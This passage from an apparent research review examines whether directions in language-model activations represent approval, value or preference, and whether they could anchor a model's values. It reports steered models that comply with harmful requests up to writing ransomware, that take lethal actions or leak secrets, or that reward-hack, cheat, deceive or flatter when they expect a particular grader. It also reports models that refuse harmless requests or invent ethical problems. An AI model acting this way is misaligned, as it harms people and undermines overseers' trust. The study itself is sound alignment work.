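A mixture of these patterns would suggest that the axis combines several things. Researchers could also record the model's activations while it reads about kind and cruel acts without having to answer anything. If the axis still separated kind acts from cruel ones, it would represent more than whether the model is about to say yes. Lu and colleagues predict that the axis matters little in tasks that require no stance, such as adding 3 and 8.

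Even if the axis did turn out to represent goodness, it would reflect which policies Qwen supports, and the people affected might oppose them.

### Value as expected success

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, "value" has a technical meaning that is easy to confuse with human values. It is the reward the system can expect from its current position. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a version for a model that is partway through answering a question:

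V(s) = E[r | s]

Here s is the text so far, r is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if not, and E is the average over the ways the model might continue. If 7 in 10 continuations would end in a correct answer, the value is 0.7. The definition doesn't depend on whether the task is worth doing, so a convincing phishing email has a high value if success means deceiving the reader.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in Qwen3-8B that represents this kind of value:

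1. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt.
2. At some point in each conversation the player works out the rule, and from then on succeeds at the first try.
3. They ran Qwen on these conversations and took the first paragraph that the player wrote after the discovery.
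4. They averaged the activations after the token that satisfied the rule and subtracted the average before it.

For 25 new rules, the resulting axis distinguished the part of a paragraph before success from the part after it with an AUROC above 0.95. But the part after success always comes later in the paragraph, so a direction that only tracks position could also score well.

Their tests on other material are stronger. Jiang and colleagues had Qwen answer 455 questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, then asked it whether each answer was correct. Activations were further along the value axis when Qwen said "yes" than when it said "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed. Steering towards high value likewise produced more "yes" answers to the first question and fewer to the second. This is evidence that the value axis does not simply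 track saying "yes", a possibility that has not been tested for the support axis.

Steering also changed how the model worked:

| Steering | Mathematics | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards high value | Less self-correction, with fewer phrases like "Wait" | Shorter code with fewer comments |
| Towards low value | More self-correction and changes of approach | Longer code with rambling comments |

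High value thus resembles confidence, which isn't always justified. In another test, working code generally scored higher than damaged code. But the axis separated the original more clearly from a working copy with its variables renamed to single letters than from a copy with a real bug. It seems to respond partly to whether the code looks normal.

To see whether training changes what the model assigns high value to, Jiang and colleagues made 50 versions of Qwen, using DPO to teach each one to pick a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list. After training, the versions chose their word 88% of the time, up from 27%. The share of trials in which that word scored highest along the value axis rose from 21% to 36.2%, though nothing in the training referred to the axis. The training also affected coding, an unrelated task. When a model had to use its preferred word in variable names,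 it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as it did when steered towards high value.

This result is encouraging for anchoring because ordinary preference training can connect rewarded behaviour to a direction the model already has, as Berg and Kaiser found for valence. It is also worrying because the model learned to associate its word with the expectation of success rather than with goodness, given that people don't think accordions are better than dolphins.

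### Vectors from rewarded and punished episodes

Judgement tasks and word games contain a lot of language about right and wrong. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tried to study reward without such language. They built a maze of emoji tiles chosen to have no emotional associations. One kind of tile gives a reward, another gives a penalty, and the rest give a small penalty for each step. The model never sees the whole maze and moves by exchanging text messages.

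Han and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct and several other models to navigate the maze. They computed one vector from the activations for moves that led to the rewarded tile and another for moves that led to the punished tile. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely, and it lined up with vectors for negative emotions like those Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. Steering the models with it in settings unrelated to mazes made them describe themselves more negatively, doubt their answers, backtrack excessively and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

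These effects did not depend on which emoji carried the reward, and they largely remained when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning. The vectors also worked in models that had never been trained on the maze, including models trained only to predict text. Han and colleagues therefore argue that maze training used a direction that already existed. They call it a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. They do not claim that the system feels anything.

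On mathematics and general-knowledge questions, correct answers scored higher on the axis than wrong answers that the model gave with similar confidence, so confidence doesn't fully explain the axis.

Williams (2026) argues in *Do bots feel bad?* that this experiment and similar ones don't adequately distinguish valence from preferences and value judgements. The maze doesn't isolate approval either, because reaching the rewarded tile is a success, the trained model's usual choice, and the outcome approved in training. It would be more informative to compare episodes in which these differ, such as one where a model passes a test by cheating and one where it honestly reports that it couldn't pass. The honest report should score higher than the cheating on a direction that represents approval, and lower on one that represents going well.

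### What a mixed target would reward

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to confirm a load calculation that contains an error. Suppose also that the assistant's training rewards a direction that weights approval, agreement and confidence equally.

| Answer | The engineer approves after reflection | Agrees with the engineer | Sounds sure | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points out the error but is unsure how large it is | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
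| Confirms the calculation without hesitation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The worse answer scores higher, and removing confidence from the direction would only make the two answers tie. With other weights, the worse answer still scores higher whenever agreement and confidence together outweigh approval.

Another problem with a target that includes expected success is that it depends on what the model is already trying to do. If a model is trying to hide a mistake, the thought that nobody will notice counts as going well. Raising its score for going well would reinforce its current aims, whereas anchoring is supposed to give it better ones.

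Such a target could also discourage difficult but useful work. Across about 57,000 real user prompts, Jiang and colleagues found that Qwen's value scores were highest for narrowly specified requests, such as extracting a figure from a passage, and lowest for open-ended or politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The pattern was absent from the base model, so later training produced it. If a model could choose or reinterpret its tasks, rewarding high value scores would favour narrow ones.

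*desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* points out the more direct danger that training could make a model worse at noticing its own mistakes. The welfare axis helps a model register whether it is succeeding, so training that moves the activations of a failing run towards those of a successful one might teach the model to represent failure as success. The steering results make this plausible, since a push towards high value reduced self-correction.

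Developers might still have reason to care whether a model represents things as going well. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) found that rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers raised several signs of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. Fine-tuning the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both. But the benefit came from changing how the model responds to failure, which is a much more modest aim than specifying what it should value. It also works only if the model can still detect its failures.

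### Evidence that the directions can come apart

Models seem to have several directions for these things, which makes the problem less serious than it would be if they had only one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compares two directions that help distinguish true statements from false ones. One works for affirmative statements but gets their negations backwards, so it mixes truth with the form of the sentence. The other works for both. At layer 7, the mixed direction accounts for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%, but by the middle layers the general direction accounts for more. Researchers who look only at early layers may therefore find truth and affirmation combined in a model that separates them in later layers.

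Truth can also be separated from expressed confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports earlier work by Miao and Ungar, who found that a probe for accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the direction for confidence expressed in words. That is weak evidence on its own, but the paper also describes a study that compared accuracy and confidence in models' behaviour. The models' expressed confidence was a better predictor of whether they would later commit to an answer than of whether the answer was correct. The probabilities they assigned to their answers did track correctness after calibration.

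The evidence on agreement is more detailed. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) had users make true or false claims about simple arithmetic and facts that the models demonstrably knew. They computed difference-of-means directions for agreeing with a true claim, agreeing with a false one, and praising the user. In Qwen3-30B, the two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers but only 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both. Steering along each direction changed the matching behaviour and had little effect on the other two.

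Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents two distinct kinds of agreement. There is a simpler possibility. Suppose the model represents whether it agrees and whether the claim is true, and each has its own perpendicular direction. Agreement with true claims then lies along (a, b) and agreement with false ones along (a, −b), where a is the size of the agreement signal and b that of the truth signal. Their cosine is

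(a² − b²) / (a² + b²)

This measure is 1 when the truth signal is absent, as it may be in early layers, and 0 when the two signals are equally strong. On either interpretation, the model distinguishes agreeing with someone from agreeing with the truth, so training could in principle reward one without the other. The result for praise is less impressive because the examples were stock compliments such as "You are fantastic", which a model can recognise from the words alone.

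None of these experiments separates approval from success, but a side result in *The Value Axis* comes closest. Jiang and colleagues built a second direction, called the boundary axis, from the same word-game conversations by subtracting the paragraph in which the player discovers the rule from the paragraph written after the first +1. They compared the two axes in ten of the models trained to prefer a word.

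| Test | Value axis | Boundary axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training raises the preferred word's score when the model says it | Yes | Yes |
| Training raises the word's score when it appears in the user's list | Hardly | Yes |

In the original model, steering a word in the user's list along the boundary axis raised how often the model chose it from 37.7% to 44.1% of trials. Steering it along the value axis did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the boundary axis represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval, while the value axis represents the model's confidence in its own course.

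That makes the boundary axis a better candidate for anchoring than the value axis, which comes from the same model and conversations. But the user in the game approves of any paragraph that contains a dash, so the axis may represent only what earns a +1. A harder test would use the same axis to compare an honest diagnosis with flattery.

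## Whose approval the direction tracks

A direction that represents approval in a language model could track the approval of the character the model is playing, the judge it expects, or the people it learned from, who disagree with one another. If the direction tracks the character's approval, tying an AI's values to it would fix those values less firmly than it seems to, because what counts as approved would change with the character.

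### A vector fitted to a model's choices

The most direct evidence on this comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let the model complete whichever it chose. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility μ for each task. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

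P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Two tasks with equal utilities each win half the time, and a task whose utility is higher by 1 wins about 84% of the time.

They then ran the model on each task alone, recorded the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message, and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility. The probe's weights are the preference vector. Since each prompt contains only one task, the probe can't succeed by detecting which of two options the model is about to name.

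| Test | Gemma | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with utilities of new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Same, for topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Separation of true from false statements (Cohen's d) | 1.9 | 1.27 |

A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model did worse on new tasks and fell further behind on new topics, so the content of the tasks doesn't fully explain the result.

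Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. If the scores follow bell curves, a d of 1.9 means a true statement outscores a false one in about 91% of random pairs. Nobody had trained the probe on truth. An assistant that prefers to say true things would produce this result, but the result also means the preference vector is not separate from truth.

The vector also follows changes in preference. When a prompt stated that the model adored or hated a subject such as cheese, the shift in the probe's scores for tasks on that subject correlated with the shift in the model's choices at about 0.95. In a subtler test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or disliked something, then ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score rose between the two versions. The matching task came first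 in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

To test whether the vector affects choices, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. In Gemma, at a strength of 6% of the typical activation length, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers picked the 6% limit after looking at the results, so these percentages slightly overstate the effect, but it is still far larger than most steering results for valence.

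Yet Gemma's choices barely depend on this direction. Removing it from every token left 98–99% of choices unchanged, whereas removing a random direction left 75–96% unchanged. The model can evidently reach the same choices in other ways, so training that acted on this direction alone might leave much of the computation behind them unaffected.

### When the character changes

All of these scores come from the model's default persona, the helpful assistant, or small variations on it. Gilg and colleagues also prompted Gemma to be Damien Kross, a character who takes pleasure in cruelty. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For every request, they supplied a response that fulfilled it and read the probe at the end of that response. The table shows the average score for harmful items minus the average for harmless ones.

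| What scored the conversation | Assistant | Evil persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference vector in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on a separate text-embedding model | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Along the same vector, the model represents harmless responses as better when it plays the assistant and harmful ones as better when it plays Damien Kross. On the same conversations, including the persona prompt, the embedding model's gap between harmless and harmful responses shrank but did not change sign. Wording alone can therefore explain some of the shift, but probably not the reversal.

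Something similar happened with truth. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, the separation between true and false statements went from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements scored higher than true ones.

The reversal for harm is less general than it looks from the headline numbers. It appeared clearly only in Gemma at the end of the supplied response. In Qwen, and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

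Adding the vector to a harmless task made even the evil persona choose that task, against its instructions. This is evidence against the vector representing obedience to the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues accept that the vector could still be related to how much a task stands out in the prompt.

Even on the plain reading, that the direction tracks what the current character favours, it would be a poor anchor for a model's values, because those values could change while the vector stayed the same. Training that rewarded a high score would reward kindness while the model remained the assistant, but it would reward sabotage if a prompt, or the training itself, turned the model into someone like Damien Kross.

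### Steering the whole character

Gilg and colleagues also added the vector to open-ended conversations and had another AI model rate the answers for evilness without knowing how they were produced. On questions about itself, which gave it nothing to refuse, the evil persona's score rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The assistant's score stayed at the bottom of the scale, at about 1.02, at every steering strength. When the evil persona was asked in one conversation what makes a life meaningful, Gemma dropped the role and recommended empathy and growth without steering, but praised betrayal and other people's screams with it.

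The vector can be unsafe even when the model stays the assistant. Steering upwards raised the assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and the results included working ransomware. Harmful requests score low on this vector, but raising a request's score presumably makes the model represent it as one it favours, so it has less reason to refuse.

A more targeted experiment supports this explanation. Researchers gave Gemma long business documents that contained an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the vector at the words describing the problem made the model less likely to point it out. Subtracting it at the corresponding words in a harmless version made the model invent an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when they steered an unrelated passage instead.

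A model can therefore score highly either by doing something it already evaluates highly or by raising its evaluation of what it is doing. The score is useful as an anchor only in the first case.

### What carries over between characters

Gilg and colleagues tested seven personas in all, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. They trained a probe on each persona and applied it to the others. If a probe had learned only one persona's preferences, it could predict another's no better than the overlap between the two sets of preferences would allow. For the evil persona, that overlap with the assistant was slightly negative (−0.146), but the assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities at +0.243.

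| What they tried to carry over | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reading preferences across prompted personas, Gemma | Better than the overlap in tastes for all 42 ordered pairs |
| Steering the other six personas with the assistant's vector, Gemma | Share choosing the steered task went from about 5% to 95% |
| Reading preferences of characters trained into Llama-3.1-8B | Better than the overlap in tastes for all 11 characters |
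| Reading preferences across the assistant and a sadist trained into Qwen | Correlations of −0.10 and 0.05 |
| Steering the assistant itself, Qwen | A change of at most 6 points at the usual strength, against 94 in Gemma, and at most 17 at much greater strengths |

The personas share the direction only partly. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. Across pairs of personas other than the assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was reading. The vector thus partly reflects the values of the persona used in training and partly those of the persona that is active. Training on several personas makes it track the active persona more closely. With the number of tasks held constant, average transfer rose from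 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

The failure with Qwen's sadist matters more than a single result usually would, because that character came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt, and anchoring would also change a model's weights. A vector that keeps working when a prompt changes the model's persona might stop working when training changes it. But this is one sadist in one model, and the fine-tuned characters in Llama gave the opposite result. The steering failure in Qwen comes from a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.

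### Human and automated judges

A prompt can also change who will judge the model's answer without changing the model's character. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, an early report on Qwen3.6-27B, describes a steering vector built from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says that a script or similar program will verify the model's answer, and the other says that a person will evaluate it. The researchers took the difference of means at the last token before the answer and added it at layer 36.

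Steering towards automated grading made the model more willing to cause a person's death or leak company secrets in simulated workplaces. In text adventures, it sought more power and did more physical harm. It also gave more false answers to questions it could answer correctly, sometimes reasoning that common misconceptions are often the "right" answer on trivia tests. Steering towards human grading mostly had the opposite effect. The model cheated less at chess and wrote a better answer even though a flawed marking rule would give it a lower score.

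But expecting a human judge also made some behavior worse. The model became more sycophantic on three benchmarks. It also exploited impossible programming tests more often, though it usually explained at length what it had done. In the text adventures, it became less violent but more deceptive and manipulative. One of the researchers suggested that this is because a person, unlike a script, can be deceived. Expecting a human judge thus brings out flattery that wins approval as well as conduct that people approve of.

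The prompts differ in both who judges an answer and what is judged, because a script checks whether it is correct while a person judges its quality. A commenter on the report separated these two differences by writing prompts for all four combinations, then repeated some of the tests. Each cell in the table gives the result of steering towards the human or quality end, then towards the machine or correctness end. The reward-hacking gap measures how far answers satisfy a flawed marking rule at the expense of quality.

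| Vector | Rate of lethal action | Reward-hacking gap | Truthfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both differences together | 0.54, 0.88 | 13, 23 | 0.870, 0.823 |
| Machine versus human only | 0.72, 0.72 | 12, 23 | 0.870, 0.838 |
| Correctness versus quality only | 0.56, 0.78 | 18, 15 | 0.848, 0.842 |
| Random | 0.66, 0.72 | 18, 17 | 0.841, 0.851 |

The judge's identity seems to affect honesty and reward hacking, while what the judge rewards affects violence. These rates come from weak steering. At three times that strength, even the random vector changed the rates of lethal action and leaking by 40 points or more in some comparisons, so the large effects at high strength are hard to interpret.

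As a further control, the researchers used a vector for the difference between mentioning a human grader and mentioning no grader. Steering towards the human grader reduced misconduct in the workplace scenarios, but steering away from it did not increase misconduct. The harm in those scenarios therefore seems to come from expecting a machine grader rather than from no longer thinking of a human one.

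They favour the explanation that the model adopts a different persona, perhaps one that treats its task as a game to exploit. Another possibility is that it has learned what each kind of grader rewards. That would explain the terse answers and the cheating, but would hardly explain why the model would expect a marking script to reward wanting people dead. The evidence comes from one vector in one fairly small model, and preliminary tests with ordinary prompts pointed the same way. If the result holds in larger models, a direction for approval would need testing under both expectations, since much of a model's later training uses automated checks.

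### The same direction in several languages

The people whose approval matters also speak different languages. In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) translated the verbs and questions used to compute BERT's moral direction into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese. They then computed the direction for these four languages and English, in the multilingual model XLM-R and in five monolingual models.

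The scores correlated with people's answers at 0.74 to 0.86 in XLM-R, and at similar levels in the single-language models. Within XLM-R, the scores for any two languages correlated at 0.78 to 0.95. The test was unlikely to find differences between languages, so these correlations are weak evidence that the moral direction keeps its meaning across them. People's answers came from the earlier study of BERT, which had collected none specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. Its questions were not meant to reveal cultural differences, and nearly everyone rates murder below greeting a friend, for example.

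Film subtitles were a harder test. XLM-R scored "pure poison" at −0.69 in English but +0.65 in German ("Pures Gift"), probably because the German word for poison looks like the English word "gift". The German for "I'll strangle you!" scored +0.90, and no similar resemblance explains that score.

Hämmerl and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Even after they reworded statements that the models misread, no model's pattern of answers matched the average pattern of people in any of the four countries they compared. The models' answers differed from one language to another, but not in the way people's answers do.

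A version of XLM-R trained on translated sentence pairs gave much more similar scores across languages. Hämmerl and colleagues suspect that this training erased cultural differences by pulling every language towards English. This complicates the condition that a direction should keep its meaning across contexts, because a direction that means "the people concerned approve" can keep that meaning while its scores differ between communities. Identical scores everywhere may be a sign that it represents only one community's approval.

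Later studies have the same difficulty. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for seven concepts, including fairness, deontology and harmfulness, in 16 languages. In three families of models, the vectors separated positive from negative texts well above chance in every language known to be in the training data. In models trained mostly on English, the English vectors differed somewhat from the others, and transfer between common and rare languages was mainly in one direction. But Xu and colleagues machine-translated all the texts from English and kept the original labels. Their results show that a model can recognise English-labelled values in Swahili or Tamil, but not how speakers of those languages would have labelled the texts.

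*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgements and reasoning of 13 open models across languages. The judgements varied a good deal with the language and were usually most accurate in English, even when the correct answers came from Chinese speakers. The reasoning varied much less, and utilitarian arguments were the most common in five of six languages. The values a model associated with a language matched the speakers' values only sparsely and inconsistently.

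*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind change the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning together, so their results don't show which change affected the verdict. Even one person's approval can depend on the language of the question. Bilinguals often give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas in a foreign language than in their own.

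### Schwartz's circle of values

A direction for approval places everything on a single scale, but people approve of things for different reasons. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) next to each other and conflicting values such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides.

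In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for ten of these values in Qwen2.5-7B and other open models. For each value, they computed a difference-of-means vector between answers to real user queries that express the value and answers that don't. They did this once with answers the model gave when told to hold the value and once with answers it gave without that instruction, then took the component that the two vectors share. The first two principal components of the ten shared directions account for 72.5% of their variance, and plotting the directions on these components roughly reproduces Schwartz's circle.

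*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) calls it an open question whether an English steering vector for morality can influence a model prompted in another language. The vectors for Schwartz's values, which came from English, do seem to work in other languages. On a six-point questionnaire about values, the unprompted vectors raised the relevant scores by 1.86 points in English and by between 1.29 (Korean) and 2.13 (Spanish) in four other languages. These figures are somewhat favourable because the researchers had tuned the steering on the same questionnaire.

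The vectors from prompted answers steered more strongly, but they also contained a component that promoted obedience in general. The difference between the prompted and unprompted vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, and adding that direction made Llama-3.1-8B far more likely to follow system prompts that encouraged harmful answers. On one set of requests, the success rate rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. If a researcher instructed a model to care about approval and extracted the resulting direction, that direction might also include a good deal of general compliance.

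Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the circle more strictly, with 20 values and about 26,000 examples. If 20 values are evenly spaced, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and two values k steps apart should have a similarity of

cos(18° × k)

which runs from 0.95 for neighbours to −1 for opposites. The table shows how well the ranking of actual similarities in Qwen3.5-9B matched the ranking that the theory predicts.

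| How they obtained the value vectors | Before instruction tuning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Three methods that optimize for the desired answer | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Even 0.51 is only a moderate match. Some of that match may come from the data, because a single argument can express several values, making related values look alike. The correlations fell when the researchers favoured examples with a single label, though the gap between kinds of method remained.

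That gap is the most useful result for anchoring. The optimized vectors moved the target value about as well as the others. But steering with a difference of means also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while the optimized vectors' effects on other values showed no such pattern. A vector can therefore produce the right answers without reproducing the relations to other values that help define the target value. The drop after instruction tuning is also unwelcome, since developers would be anchoring tuned models.

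### One scale for many values

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether moral judgement reduces to perceived harm or, as Moral Foundations Theory holds, divides into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of these five foundations in 14 models. The directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and steering along them shifted the models' answers on the matching foundations. Yu and colleagues take this as support for several foundations over a single dimension of harm.

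Their method, however, favors finding separate foundations. To build the direction for care, they subtracted the average activation for other kinds of scenario. This removes any general sense of wrongness that all the scenarios share and leaves only the differences between foundations. Abootorabi and colleagues likewise subtracted the average of all 20 value vectors before comparing them. Because both studies removed what the categories had in common, neither is evidence against a general direction for good and bad. Kuusinen deliberately removed a large general factor from people's ratings, which also contained finer distinctions, and models may well have both.

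Whether the general direction is enough depends on how often values conflict. On a perfect circle, a scale that points at one value gives a score of

cos(θ)

to a value θ degrees away. A scale that points at self-direction would score conformity at −1 and ignore values a quarter of the way round. Averaging all the values doesn't produce a fair compromise either, since directions spaced evenly around a circle add up to zero. Whatever remains in a real model is the part that all the values share. That part could tell cruelty from kindness, but it could not decide between a teenager's wish to leave home and a family's wish that the teenager stay.

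### People who disagree

Pooling people raises the same problem as pooling values. Suppose that one number in a model's activations represents how much an act helps people, and another represents how far it departs from tradition. Everyone likes help. Seventy per cent of raters also like departures from tradition, and thirty per cent dislike them equally strongly. The two groups' directions are then (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a direction fitted to everyone's average rating is

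0.7 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (1, −1) = (1, 0.4)

| Act | Activation | Majority | Minority | Pooled direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful and traditional | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Neither helpful nor harmful, breaks with tradition | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Slightly harmful, breaks with tradition | (−0.3, 1) | 0.7 | −1.3 | 0.1 |

The pooled direction gives the last act a mildly favourable score, although nobody mildly approves of it and the minority objects strongly. A better probe wouldn't help, because the researcher removed the disagreement by averaging the ratings. The researcher could keep a separate direction for each group, or score each act by the judge who approves of it least, but somebody would still have to decide which groups count and how much, which is a political decision that a model's activations can't settle.

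The preference vector depends on the persona the model adopts, which makes it a poor anchor but might be useful here. Gilg and colleagues scored liberal and conservative statements while Qwen played a progressive Democrat and then a conservative Republican, and the difference in scores changed sign. A developer could in principle have a model play each affected person in turn and use the vector to read off what that person would favour. The same vector would then work for many people, and the developer would choose openly whom to include.

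This works only if the model gives the same verdict when playing a person as it would by understanding that person. Models readily play stereotypes, and a model playing a Republican may not judge as a particular Republican voter would. It would also be far better if the model could remain the assistant and predict what someone else would think, as Christiano's Arthur does with Hugh. The closest evidence is discouraging, because the models in Berg and Kaiser's experiment attributed the same hidden valence to every visitor, even one with no information about the zones. To test the preference vector, a researcher could describe a person who hates cheese, ask the assistant which recipes that person would like, and compare the scores with those obtained when the model plays the person. If the scores followed the assistant's own tastes when it was predicting the person's, the vector would represent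 what the model favours, and a developer would have to find another representation of what people approve of.

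## Turning a direction into a training signal

Developers already train models on a direction that represents approval, but they create it from human ratings instead of finding it in an existing model. This direction is the last layer of a reward model, which scores answers during later training. Researchers have also begun to train models on directions found by probing, but so far only for properties simpler than approval.

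### The direction inside a reward model

A language model's final step turns the last activation into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually replace that step with one that produces a single number:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the last layer's activation at the end of the answer, and training determines w and b. This is the formula for a linear probe, so a standard reward model measures approval along the direction w.

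The training data are pairs of answers in which a person preferred one to the other. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the gap between the rewards into a probability. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the reward model gives an 88% chance that a rater would choose it, and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The constant b cancels out, so a reward of 0 has no particular meaning.

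The gap reflects how often raters prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If 88% of raters prefer A to B, the gap should settle near 2 whether A merely has neater headings or B recommends a fatal dose. Arthur went over the bridge in Christiano's example because of this weakness.

The direction also differs from one found by probing. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so it can succeed only if the model's activations already separate approved answers from disapproved ones. Reward-model training usually adjusts the model's earlier layers as well as w. The loss falls when the preferred answer's activation moves along w and the rejected answer's moves the other way, so training can create a separation that wasn't there. A reward model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the original model had a direction for approval.

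Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, consider this freedom a weakness because a large reward model can fit a limited set of comparisons in many ways, some of which generalize badly. A small probe on existing activations can fit them in far fewer ways and needs fewer labels. But if the labels mix approval with pleasantness, a probe can learn the mixture just as a reward model can.

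### What raters reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues studied seven widely used preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's text embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder to split these differences into 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any pair, and had a language model describe each feature. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

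The table shows some of the results. LMArena is a site where users compare chatbots, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. The other three contain either conversations about values or votes from Reddit.

| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | LMArena | +19 |
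| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Helps with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Is optimistic and omits criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
| Gives a definite, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | PRISM | −8 |

These effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted raters' choices with an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model and 0.5 for chance, so they achieved roughly two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance.

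A reward model trained on such data literally learns an approval direction, because people did choose these answers. But much of what they chose is formatting, confidence and cheerfulness. Many of the LMArena votes against refusals came from users who had asked for toxic content and preferred the answer that supplied it. These votes reflect the momentary approval of the person who asked, and other people might well object. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its performance on other tests didn't suffer.

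Some preferences depend on circumstances that the reward model may not learn. Raters in Community Alignment disliked answers that stressed sustainability (−34 points), apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to their questions. A reward model could also penalize such answers when sustainability is relevant. The datasets also conflict, yet developers often combine them. For example, flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

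In an earlier study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues examined how much of such feedback ends up in the trained model itself. They fine-tuned small models of up to 2 billion parameters and trained probes on the layers that had changed most. The probes distinguished the rewarded kind of text from the penalized kind with at least 99.8% accuracy. However, the examples were rewrites designed to contrast, so they would probably be easy to tell apart even in a model without this training.

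The probes did much worse at estimating the size of a reward. In one task, the reward for a text depended on human ratings of its words. The rank correlation between the probes' estimates and the true ratings was only 0.09 in the best of three models and indistinguishable from chance in the other two. For "precious", which people had rated 2.7 on a scale from −4 to 4, one probe estimated −0.81. But the probes got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. These models had at most 160 million parameters, so current models may well represent the size of a reward better.

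### Four ways to use a direction

Once researchers have a direction, they can use it in at least four ways.

| Use | What it changes | Target in the example below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steer along it at run time | Activations only | Ten of Schwartz's values |
| Reward a high read-out | Weights, by reinforcement learning | False claims |
| Pick preferred and rejected answers with it | Weights, by DPO | Toxic language |
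| Choose the direction before training | Weights, from the start | The colour red |

### Steering at run time

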